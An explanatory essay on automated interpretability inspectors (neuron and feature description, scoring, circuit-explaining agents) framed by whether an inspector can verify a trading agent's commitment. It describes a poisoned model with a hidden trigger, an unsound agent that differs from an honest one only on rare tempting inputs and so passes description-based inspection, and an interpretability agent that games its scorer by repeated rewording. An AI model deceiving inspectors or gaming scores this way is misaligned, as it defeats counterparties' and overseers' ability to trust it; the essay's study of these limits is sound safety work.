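# Automated inspectors of neural networks' commitments, and who vouches for the inspector

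## Why checking a network's commitment calls for an automated inspector

Automated inspectors are AI systems that examine other neural networks and report what they find. Some briefly describe what one part of a network responds to. Others explain how several parts work together, or search a whole model for behaviour that its developer has not disclosed. The purpose of most of this work is to understand and audit models, but it is also relevant to the older problem of how to make a promise believable.

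In game theory, a commitment is a limit that a party puts on its own later choices. It is credible if the other side has good reason to expect the party to follow through. The standard example is a general who burns the bridges behind his troops, so that he can't retreat and the enemy can see that he can't. A bare promise lacks both properties, because the promiser can change his mind and someone who never meant to keep the promise would use the same words. Schelling noted in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a buyer may lie about his income, and an intention is harder to check than an income. Checking is somewhat easier when a program will make the decision, because the program already exists at the time of the promise and the other side can read it.

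### Programs that read each other's code

The prisoner's dilemma shows what such reading can achieve. Two players each choose, once, to cooperate or to defect. The experiments in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) use a version in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. Defecting earns one point more whatever the other player does (3 rather than 2, or 0 rather than −1), so two self-interested players both defect and get nothing instead of 2 each. Promising to cooperate doesn't help, because there is no second round in which to punish a liar.

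Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, let the players submit programs instead of actions. Because a program is also a file, another program can read it before acting. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The two files match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player switches to a different program in the hope of getting 3, the files no longer match, the opponent's program defects, and the switcher gets 0 at best. Neither player can gain by switching alone, so the pair is a program equilibrium. McAfee, Howard and Rubinstein had each described the same program earlier, as *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) recounts. Tennenholtz also proved that, in any game, programs of this kind can sustain every achievable outcome that gives each player at least the payoff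 the others could hold that player down to.

The matching test is brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other copy defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. A sturdier program, DupocBot (short for "defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. Critch, Dennis and Russell showed in 2022 that two DupocBots cooperate once the length limit is large enough, even though each needs a proof about the other that seems to depend on a proof about itself. Duclaux and colleagues have since put the theory into Lean, a system that checks proofs mechanically.

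In both schemes, a player does not have to take anyone's word, because it either compares two files or finds a proof in a system whose rules it already accepts.

### Where weights differ from source code

A neural network is a program too, and its owner could hand over the file. The file contains weights, the numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs at each step. A large language model has billions of them.

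Comparing files is still possible but rarely useful, because two firms will not normally run the same network, and networks that behave identically can have different weights. Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, reordered, rescaled and padded the internal units of small networks without changing their behaviour. Proving how a network will behave is also difficult. A programmer writes source code with a branch for each case, and a proof can follow the branches, but training adjusts all the weights together and leaves no such structure to follow. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, draw this contrast between opaque weights and code that people can inspect, test and sometimes formally verify. Language models can read such code fairly well. Given 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma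 with every name in the code scrambled, the best model predicted correctly in 84% of cases whether the strategy would keep cooperating with a cooperative opponent for ten rounds.

Some networks' weights are easier to interpret than others. Crayton gave a mid-sized open language model the weights of networks that play repeated games, 1,218 weights per network, and asked for the rules each network follows. The model recovered the rules in 62 of 66 replies. Crayton checked the replies against every sequence of opponent moves up to ten rounds. For networks this small, something close to the program-reading schemes might well work.

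It can work on larger networks if their structure is simple enough. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, a frontier language model from OpenAI, write the 20,486 weights of a network that plays the arcade game Breakout. Two models then independently translated the weights into Python code, and both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. However, Astra had designed the network as a program and left about 96% of its weights at zero, whereas a network that learns the game by trial and error uses nearly all of its weights.

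Astra did less well on networks that Goworek and colleagues had trained themselves. For one that played Whac-A-Mole, Astra identified the game and its nine holes, but wrongly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them and avoiding the whacking action. In another test, the team trained two small language models and poisoned one so that a trigger word would make it produce gibberish. Told that one of the two was poisoned, Astra picked the right one in all 10 runs but never found the trigger. Knowing that something is wrong with a network is useful, but anyone relying on its promise needs to know what it will do when it has to keep that promise.

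Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, tested on image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. Claude did accurate arithmetic on the first and last layers and seemed to fill in the rest from datasets it already knew. It mistook a network that sorts satellite images with 99.6% accuracy for one that recognises animals. Most of these results come from single runs, so the exact pattern may not hold up, but the networks are tiny compared with any that a company would let negotiate on its behalf.

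### What an inspector can look at

It is hard to start from a network's raw weights, but an inspector with white-box access, meaning access to the network's internals, can also run the network and watch what happens inside it. (With black-box access, it can only send inputs and read outputs.) Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies networks this way. Its basic vocabulary is small, and Astra's Breakout network illustrates it well because the job of each part is known.

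A neuron is a unit of a network that adds up its weighted inputs and passes on one number, called its activation. In the Breakout network, two neurons track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land.

Trained networks tend to spread a concept over many neurons, so researchers look for features, which *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) defines as directions in the space of activations that encode interpretable concepts. With two neurons, for example, the concept "deadline" might lie along the direction (0.6, 0.8). If the neurons' activations are 3 and 4, the feature's value is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. If they are 4 and −3, the value is 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0, even though the activations have the same overall size (their squares add up to 25 both times).

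A sparse autoencoder finds those directions. It is a second network that learns to express the activations at some point in the first network as a sum of features from a very large set, only a few of which are active at once. For a sentence about a late shipment, it might activate one feature for deadlines and another for freight, and leave thousands at zero.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce one behaviour. The six Breakout neurons form a circuit with the units that move the paddle towards the predicted column. A causal intervention tests this account of the network by changing a component and observing the output. One such test is to set the two direction neurons to zero while the network keeps playing. If the paddle starts going to the wrong column, the account has passed this test, but if nothing changes, something is probably wrong with it.

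### Why the inspector is itself an AI system

People can check a network's commitment by hand, but the work is slow. Anthropic reported in 2025 that understanding the circuits its method found took a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of a few dozen words, and that the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation. According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, most of the field's successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, but a promise about future conduct covers situations that nobody can list in advance.

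Better interpretability tools have left people with more to inspect. Sparse autoencoders find millions of features in a large model, and Goworek and colleagues observe that interpretability methods now produce far more material than anyone can read. For circuits, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports that software has made it more efficient to locate the important components, but that working out what each one does is still largely manual and becomes less feasible as models grow.

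So researchers have started using language models to read networks' internals, though covering a whole network is expensive even for them. In the simplest setup, a language model looks at data about one neuron or feature and writes a description. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes more ambitious systems, in which agents choose which tools to apply from among sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and causal interventions.

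### A trade that depends on an inspection

Suppose that company A runs a trading agent, a neural network that makes deals on its behalf, and that the agent promises company B to honour an agreement even when breaking it would be more profitable. A is the committer, the party that makes the promise and opens its network to inspection. B is the counterparty, which must decide whether to rely on the promise. B cares about the agent's policy, which is the network viewed as a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The policy is sound if it will keep the promise and unsound otherwise.

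B gains 10 if it relies on the promise and the agent keeps it. B loses 10 if it relies and the agent breaks it, and gets 0 by declining the deal. If B believes with probability p that the policy is sound, relying is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

on average. That is zero at p = 0.5, so B relies on the promise only if its belief is at least 0.5. B's prior, the belief it holds before any inspection, is 0.3. Relying would lose it 4 on average, so B declines. If A's policy happens to be sound, A loses a deal that both sides would have liked.

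Watching the agent from outside may not help much. The promise is about occasions when the agent would gain by breaking it, and the agent could have kept it so far only because no such occasion has come up yet.

A therefore lets an inspector examine the network. Say that the inspector passes 95% of sound policies and 20% of unsound ones; the 20% is its miss rate. Picture 1,000 agents like A's, of which 300 are sound and 700 unsound, in line with B's prior. The inspector passes 285 of the sound ones and 140 of the unsound ones, so a pass puts A's agent in a group of 425 of which 285 are sound. In the form of Bayes' rule:

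P(sound | pass) = (0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.20) = 0.285 / 0.425 ≈ 0.67

With a belief of 0.67, B values relying at about 3.4 and takes the deal. If the inspector had failed the policy, B's belief would have dropped to about 0.03 and B would have declined, as it would have without an inspection. Averaged over both results, the inspection is worth 1.45 to B.

The inspector does not have to be very good for this to work. With the other numbers fixed, its miss rate could rise to about 40% before a pass stopped being enough for B. Past that point, the inspection has no effect on B's choice. Duclaux and colleagues found a comparable jump when they gave programs only partial information about each other. Each program cooperates if the probability it assigns to its opponent being one it would itself cooperate with meets a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.8 and signals based on how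 the programs behave, there was no cooperation in equilibrium when the signals removed 47% of the uncertainty about who the opponent was, and full cooperation became possible at 48%. With a threshold of 1, cooperation required full transparency. Their library held eight short programs, so the percentages won't transfer to trading agents, but a counterparty with a cut-off like B's will show the same kind of jump.

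The 95% and the 20% are assumptions here, and B would need grounds for them. It would need to know how accurate real inspectors are when they describe a neuron, a circuit or a whole model. It would also need to know who vouches for the inspector, because B can't read the inspector's network any more than it can read A's, and doubt about the inspector moves B's estimate from 0.67 back towards 0.3. Finally, B would need to know whether A can affect the result, either by choosing a policy that this particular inspector tends to pass or by influencing the inspector during its work. If A's policy is unsound, a pass may be the only way A gets the deal, so A has a strong reason to try.

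## How models write and score descriptions of neurons and features

The smallest thing an automated inspector can report on is a single neuron or feature. The inspector usually describes it in a sentence, such as "activates on deadlines", and gives an explanation score, which measures how well the sentence predicts its activations. An inspector of company A's trading agent might base its verdict on thousands of these descriptions, so company B should know how often they are right.

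### Explain, simulate, score

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard procedure. The OpenAI team had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model with 1.5 billion weights.

GPT-4 first acted as the explainer, using inputs described in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023). The OpenAI team ran 60,000 excerpts of text through GPT-2, each 64 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, GPT-4 received the five excerpts with the highest activations, as a list of tokens with the activation next to each one, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. It received no weights and no information about how the neuron affects the rest of the network.

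A second copy of GPT-4 then acted as the simulator. It used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some new text. It had no access to the neuron's true activations, so the description limited how accurate its predictions could be.

The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. It is 1 if the two rise and fall together exactly and about 0 if the predictions are useless.

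Suppose an inspector describes a neuron in A's trading agent as "activates on deadlines". For simplicity, each snippet of text has a single activation between 0 and 10 instead of one per token.

| Snippet | True activation | Simulated activation |
|---|---|---|
| "must arrive by Friday" | 10 | 8 |
| "payment is due on the 30th" | 8 | 8 |
| "before the offer expires" | 6 | 8 |
| "wheat prices rose again" | 0 | 0 |
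| "the crates are blue" | 0 | 0 |
| "thank you for your reply" | 0 | 0 |

Both columns average 4. Write t for a true activation and s for a simulated one. The score is then

Σ(t − 4)(s − 4) / √(Σ(t − 4)² × Σ(s − 4)²) = 96 / √(104 × 96) ≈ 0.96

The description scores slightly lower because the simulator predicts an activation of 8 for three snippets on which the neuron's actual activations differ. Otherwise, the description looks excellent.

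A correlation doesn't establish that the neuron matters to the network's behaviour. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes a stricter test that Bills and colleagues also used. While GPT-2 runs, the experimenter replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the network's next-token predictions change. The experimenter then compares this with the change caused by substituting the neuron's average activation. The score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the predictions unchanged, and 0 if they change them as much as the average does. The test takes a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

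Most neurons activate rarely, so a small random sample of text may contain no activations at all. For scoring, the team therefore mixed random excerpts with ones that strongly activate the neuron, a choice that causes problems later.

### What came out for GPT-2

GPT-4 described all 307,200 of these neurons in GPT-2 XL, 6,400 in each of its 48 layers. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but that the vast majority scored poorly. It called most of the well-explained neurons "not very interesting", and descriptions of neurons in larger models scored lower. Atkinson and Feucht give an average score of 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10. Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure on random neurons from every layer and got 0.12, though they used a weaker simulator than GPT-4.

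Descriptions of neurons score poorly partly because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity, and no short description fits such a neuron. Bills and colleagues raised the average score in layer 10 to 0.718 by searching for directions that were easy to explain instead of using the individual neurons. This is a good argument for describing features rather than neurons.

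Lee and colleagues gave the explainer model ordinary text with a list of the words that strongly activated the neuron, which shortened the prompt by more than half. GPT-3.5, the weaker model, wrote better descriptions with this prompt, but GPT-4's scores hardly changed.

The descriptions scored much higher with human raters than in simulation. Five members of that team rated GPT-4's descriptions of neurons that already had fairly good scores at about 4.4 out of 5, while descriptions for the same class of neurons averaged 0.23 in simulation. The weak simulator may explain some of the gap, but a person who sees a description next to a neuron's activations can also easily find it convincing without having to predict anything from it.

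In August 2023, according to a notice reproduced by the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, OpenAI discovered that it had run GPT-2 with a slightly different version of the formula that turns a neuron's summed inputs into its activation. The network behaved almost the same, but the descriptions were based on inaccurate activation values. So an inspector acting in good faith can still examine a slightly different network from the one its report describes.

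### Checking the most confident descriptions

B could ignore every description with a poor score, so the low average may not matter. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked the quality of the high-scoring descriptions. They counted about 1,700 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, roughly 0.6% of the total, and drew 300 of them at random.

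For each description, GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fit it and put them into sentences. The team also searched a large body of text for passages that activate the neuron. On average, the neuron activated on 64% of the fitting phrases (precision), and the description covered 50% of the activating passages (recall). One neuron with the description "days of the week" didn't activate on "Thursday" in one test sentence but did activate in a sentence about Philadelphia that mentions no day. Within this top group, descriptions with higher scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1).

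Huang and colleagues' second test checked whether neurons have the causal effects that their descriptions imply. For example, GPT-2 continues the prompt "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a "years" neuron carries the year that the network uses, replacing its activation with the one it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ran swaps of this kind for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. On most tasks, swapping a set of neurons chosen by description changed the answer about as often as swapping a random set, though descriptions to do with numbers did somewhat better. Sets chosen by measuring which neurons activate on the relevant words did far better than both, so the network did contain groups of neurons with the right effect, but the descriptions were a poor guide to them. They found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the answer.

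This result matters to B. An inspector might describe a neuron in A's agent as "obligations to deliver". The neuron may activate whenever a contract mentions an obligation and still have no influence on whether the agent delivers.

### Features, and cheaper scores

Features should be easier to describe than neurons, because a sparse autoencoder aims to give each concept its own feature. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized production model at the time. They compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons and found that the features' activations were significantly easier to predict from descriptions.

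The team also had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate from 0 to 3 how well texts that activate a feature match the feature's description. Texts that activated a feature strongly matched its description well, and the match generally got worse as the activation got weaker. For example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responds most strongly to mentions of the bridge, but it also responds weakly to other monuments and similar bridges. The team found it harder to test whether a feature reliably activates on text that fits its description, because such text is hard to generate without bias.

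With millions of features, the cost of scoring also matters. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, released Delphi, a library that many researchers now use for this work. Its explainer gets 40 short passages with the activating tokens marked. Delphi then scores the description by how well it separates text that activates the feature from text that doesn't, because a sparse feature is zero almost everywhere and the main thing to predict is when it is active.

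- **Detection.** A language model reads the description and a whole passage, and decides whether the feature activates anywhere in it.
- **Fuzzing.** The passage comes with some tokens marked, and the model decides whether they are the ones on which the feature activates.

If the description is "activates on deadlines", the model in a detection test should say that the passage "must arrive by Friday" activates the feature. In fuzzing, the model should accept the passage if "Friday" is marked and reject it if "arrive" is marked. With equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, guessing scores 50% on either test. Both tests cost at least five times less than simulation. Paulo and colleagues also had people rate descriptions of 81 features. Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with those ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

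A description can fail these tests by being too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, the research group behind Delphi, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, because it covers every activation but also predicts many that never happen. "The word 'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, because it misses "won't stop".

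The choice of examples affects how specific the descriptions are. Paulo and colleagues found that an explainer given only the strongest activations writes specific descriptions that work for those but do worse on weaker ones. When it gets examples from the whole range, its descriptions hold up better overall but can become too broad to be informative. If the scorer also tests only the strongest activations, as was common practice, the score doesn't show that the specific descriptions do worse on weaker ones.

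Descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little better than those by Llama 3.1 70B, a smaller and weaker open model, and both models' descriptions were about as good as a person's. These were 2024 models, and the prompts had been tuned for Llama.

### Describing what a feature does

All these scores test descriptions against the text that activates a feature, but a promise is about what the agent will do. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) instead describes features by their effects on the network's output. One method multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the network uses to turn its final activations into words, and lists the words that the feature promotes most. The other sets the feature to a high value while the network runs on a few dozen random prompts, and lists the words whose output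 scores change most. An explainer model then turns either list into a description.

One of their features activates mostly on text about business competition and makes the model more likely to output words related to war. Neither observation explains much alone, but together they suggest that the feature contributes to phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

To test how well a description captures a feature's effect on output, the team amplified the feature while the network continued an open-ended prompt such as "I think", then did the same with two random features. They gave the three sets of text to an LLM judge, a language model that grades other systems' results. The description passed if the judge could use it to pick out the right set. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. Across four language models, descriptions based on activating text generally did better at predicting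 what activates a feature, and descriptions based on output did better at this test, in some cases by 15 to 30 points. Combining the two kinds usually worked best. Even so, the best pass rates were about 66% for features in the network's main stream of activations and 45 to 50% for those in the layers that feed into it. The team calls this test fairly noisy.

The two kinds of description often differ for the same feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared 100 pairs by hand and found that 41% were similar, 46% had one description that added to or generalised the other, and 13% had no clear connection. In a separate test, Paulo and colleagues found that features with low fuzzing scores tended slightly to have effects that were easier to describe. An inspector that uses only activating text will tend to give those features a poor description or none.

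### When careful descriptions score worse

In 2026 Parkhamchuk and Payne took 50 features from one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and compared Delphi's descriptions with ones that people had written. A good description had to cover most of the activations, stay brief, survive attempts to break it, have clear limits and mention any clear effect on the output. By that standard 19 of the 50 failed, or 38%:

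- 7 were too broad or too narrow.
- 7 described the input when the feature was really about the output.
- 2 were factually wrong. Delphi described one feature as detecting "short substrings", when it activates on tokens that end in "u".
- 3 were correct but unclear or far too long. One listed days and times over 89 words where 14 would have done.

Without the last group, 16 of 50 were misleading in substance. Two people judged one layer of one small model, so the rate may well differ elsewhere.

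Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to fix these faults. It formed a hypothesis, wrote sentences that should and shouldn't activate the feature, checked them, and revised, rather than writing a description in one go. It could also amplify a feature and observe the output. It sometimes did much better on individual features. For example, Delphi had attributed one feature to the word "on", but the agent found that it responds to nouns related to television.

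They compared the methods on 27 features. Human interpretability experts also wrote descriptions, using tools to test prompts and amplify features. The embedding score in the table is a small text-matching model's estimate of how close the description is in meaning to the passages.

| Descriptions by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Best on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 features |
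| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 features |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 feature |

The extra work did not help the agent, and the experts did only a little better than guessing on detection and fuzzing. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the scorer penalised the experts for being careful, though the experts may also have been wrong.

The clearest case is a feature that mostly activates on the phrase "so far". Delphi's description was just that phrase, and it scored 97.5% on detection. The human description, which added "thus far" and "to date" and specified which word in each phrase activates the feature, scored 59%. The scorer has to apply a description to each passage as a yes-or-no rule. If 95 of 100 activating passages contain "so far" and 5 contain one of the other phrases, the extra detail can help with at most 5 passages, and it gives the scorer several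 more conditions to get wrong in the other 95. For another feature, the expert had recognised that it anticipates a next word related to applications. This describes the feature's output, so it is little help in sorting input, and it scored 55%, against 85.5% for Delphi's description of the input.

The embedding scores support this explanation. Computing them doesn't require a language model to apply a rule, and the experts' descriptions scored within two points of the other methods' descriptions. So the experts seem to have described the right text, but their descriptions scored poorly when a language model had to apply them.

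Parkhamchuk and Payne also suggest, on what they call weak evidence, that many features have no clean description and that this limits every method. The best available score did fall from 91.6% for features that concentrate on one word to 76.7% for the most diffuse ones. But the experts scored only 70.0% even on the concentrated features, so the quality of the features can't fully explain the low scores.

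Their agent soon adapted to the scorer. It rarely used the tool for amplifying features, because knowing more about the output didn't raise its score. On one feature, it reworded the description 45 times in a row for a gain of 2%, without investigating further. A simple script that tried several styles of description and kept the highest-scoring one beat both Delphi and the agent. Once the score is used to choose a description, it is no longer independent evidence that the description is true. The score also won't reveal a misunderstanding that the explainer and scorer share.

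Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, report more success with a similar agent. It revised each description up to four times, and a revision ranked above the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Some revisions were clearly better. In one case, the agent discovered that a supposed "technology and troubleshooting" feature responds to informal French. But the percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because a revision would come first 80% of the time even if the original and four revisions were all equally good. The ranking also used the same seven measures, including detection and fuzzing, that guided the revisions.

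### Why the score says little about rare inputs

B is interested in situations where A's agent would profit from breaking its promise. Suppose one in 10,000 passages in the inspector's text is about a deadline that would be profitable to miss, and the "deadlines" neuron stays at zero on all of them. If "we would earn more by missing Friday's deadline" replaces the thank-you note in the table of six snippets, the simulator predicts 8 for it, the true activation is 0, and the score falls from 0.96 to 0.68.

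The score only falls if such a passage turns up in the sample. Huang and colleagues work through the same problem for the original procedure, which scored each description on ten excerpts, five with the highest activations and five at random. A passage on which the neuron stays at zero can't be among the first five. The chance that at least one of the random five is of the kind B cares about is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵ ≈ 0.0005

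or one in 2,000. Larger samples help only a little. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages when they compared ways of writing descriptions. With 100 random passages the chance rises to about 1%, and a single mistake among 200 passages costs half a percentage point. A description that is wrong about every tempting deal could still score 99.5%.

A feature may also activate only on inputs missing from the sample. Templeton and colleagues found that about 65% of the features in their largest autoencoder never activated over 10 million tokens, and counted these as dead. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features of Gemma 2 2B that a public database listed as dead and wrote prompts based on each feature's effect on the output. These prompts activated 62% of the features in the main stream of activations, but only 9% of those in the other layers. The share of features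 that never activate also depends on the text used. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in one large autoencoder never activated on one collection of web text, compared with only 1% on another that was closer to the autoencoder's training data.

In the trade, suppose A's agent differs from an honest one only on tempting deals. An inspector that relies on descriptions of this kind would give both the same report. If it passes 95% of sound policies, it also passes about 95% of unsound ones, a miss rate of 95% rather than the 20% B assumed. Of the 1,000 agents, 285 sound and 665 unsound ones pass, so B's belief that an agent is sound after it passes is 285/950 = 0.3, the same as before the inspection. This result doesn't depend on whether the descriptions' average score is 84% or 99%.

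The obvious remedy is to write test inputs instead of sampling them. Huang and colleagues did this for their precision measure, and the labelling agents do it when they try to disprove a hypothesis. Testing a promise this way means writing a wide range of deals that would tempt the model to break it, then checking how each feature responds to them. This should help a lot with temptations that someone has thought of.

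### What it would cost to describe everything

An inspector could try to make up for weak descriptions by being thorough. The largest autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet has 33,554,432 features. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, so running it on all of them would cost

33,554,432 × $0.39 ≈ $13 million to 33,554,432 × $1.70 ≈ $57 million

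Leaving out the 65% of features that looked dead would lower the cost to between $4.6 million and $20 million, but some of those features may activate only on rare inputs. Delphi's single-shot method is far cheaper. At the prices Paulo and colleagues give for Llama 70B, describing every feature and scoring it by detection and fuzzing would cost about $430,000, nearly all of it for scoring.

Either sum would pay for descriptions of features from one middle layer of a 2024 model. The autoencoder's features accounted for at least 65% of the variation in that layer's activations. The descriptions would cover individual features but not the circuits that connect them.

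If one unit in the trade between A and B is a million dollars, B gains $10 million when the promise is kept. An inspection with a 20% miss rate is then worth $1.45 million to B, and even the cheapest run of the agent over every feature would cost nine times that amount. A could spread the cost over many counterparties, since the descriptions stay valid until A retrains the network. The price per feature will probably also fall.

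An inspector can also describe only the features that seem relevant. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system takes a request such as "find safety-relevant features", compares activations on two sets of prompts, and keeps the features whose activations differ between them. Describing a thousand features would cost at most $1,700 at Parkhamchuk and Payne's prices, which is easily worth it for B. But the selection depends on the prompts. If a feature becomes active on a temptation that nobody included, the system would not select it and the inspector would never describe it.

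## How agents run experiments to explain circuits, and how their reports are graded

Even a correct description of one feature doesn't explain how the parts of a network combine to produce an action. To explain a circuit, researchers guess what a component does, alter it, and revise the guess if the network doesn't respond as expected. Since 2024, several groups have used language models to carry out all of these steps.

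### Agents that design their own tests

In 2023, Schwettmann and colleagues introduced a language-model agent that ran repeated experiments on black-box systems, using only text. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) extended this work to image models in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, which introduced MAIA. They believe it is the first agent to combine vision with tools for interpreting networks. It runs on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads both images and text. To answer a question, such as what a certain neuron in an image classifier responds to, MAIA writes and runs short Python programs. These can fetch the 15 images in a standard collection that activate the neuron most, generate new images from a text prompt, edit existing images, and measure the neuron's activation on any of them. In one experiment, MAIA added antelope horns to a picture of a horse, a test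 that searching ordinary photographs would not provide.

The team had MAIA describe 100 neurons in each of three image models. They compared its descriptions with those from MILAN, an older system that describes a neuron in one pass from the images that activate it most, and from human experts, who used the same tools as MAIA on a quarter of the neurons. GPT-4 then turned each description into prompts for seven images that should activate the neuron and seven that shouldn't. For example, if the description is "intricate masks", a Venetian mask should activate the neuron and a red bus shouldn't. An image generator made the images, and the team measured how strongly each one activated the neuron. MAIA's descriptions predicted these activations better than MILAN's for all three models, and often about as well as the experts'.

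Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA still needed human steering because it tended to look for confirmation of its first idea and to draw conclusions from a few images. To partly address this, MAIA can send a set of images to a fresh copy of GPT-4V, without the earlier experiments in its context, for a description of what the images have in common.

Later systems kept MAIA's design. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adapts MAIA's tools for newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA agent to label visual concepts and instructs it to conclude after 25 rounds.

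### One component, from observation to verdict

HYVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain) applies the same cycle to circuits in language models. Khan, Kohli and colleagues built it for *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* Its task is to explain what each component does in a circuit that someone has already located.

Each layer of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, has two kinds of components. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of neurons, processes each token separately.

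One of the test networks has two layers and reads a sequence of letters. After each letter, it outputs the fraction of letters so far that are "x", so for the sequence c, x, a it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3. Its circuit consists of the MLP in the first layer and one attention head in the second. HYVE, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, analysed the MLP in these steps:

1. **Observe.** HYVE recorded the MLP's output for different letters. The output for "x" was about 2.65 away from the output for other letters, while the outputs for the other letters were only 0.04 to 0.07 apart.
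2. **Hypothesise.** It proposed that the MLP marks whether each letter is an "x".
3. **Intervene.** It used activation patching, which replaces a component's output on one input with its output on another. If the hypothesis is right, giving the "x" in c, x, a the MLP output for "c" should change the network's answer to 0, 0, 0. Giving the "c" the output for "x" should change it to 1, 1, 2/3. HYVE made swaps in both directions and measured 97% and 99% of the full effect.
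4. **Decide.** HYVE has to either support or refute the hypothesis, and its instructions are to refute if the result is ambiguous. It supported this one.

After a hypothesis is refuted, HYVE proposes a new one that takes the failed one into account. It can try up to three hypotheses per component, and at each stage it has up to five attempts to get its code to run. If no hypothesis survives, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation. After examining every component, it sorts each into one of five types and describes the overall task.

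### Results on circuits with known answers

Khan and colleagues could check these explanations because the networks began as programs, from which they read off each component's role. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, has 84 circuits with 163 components in total. The circuits come from an earlier collection, InterpBench. Its makers compiled short programs into transformers, then retrained them to make the weights look more natural while preserving each component's role.

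They ran HYVE on four language models. People rated the test plans in the last row, on a sample of 17 components.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component type correct | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Description of component (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Overall task correct | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
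| Soundness of test plans (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The result in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because three of the five types apply only to MLPs and the other two only to attention heads. A rule that gives every MLP the most common MLP type and every head the most common head type would get 104 of the 163 components (64%) right without examining any of them.

The scores for the overall task have a different problem, because an agent can often work out the task from the sample inputs and outputs in its prompt. On 31 of the circuits, Khan and colleagues compared HYVE with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running on the same model. Both identified the task 77% of the time, but Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases, and in 4 it never loaded the network. HYVE is instructed to trust the examples if they conflict with the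 mechanism it has found. That makes sense for describing a task, but company B wants an inspection because it can't rely on examples of the trading agent's past behaviour.

So the descriptions of components are the best measure of how well HYVE reads a network's internals, and the highest score was 0.59.

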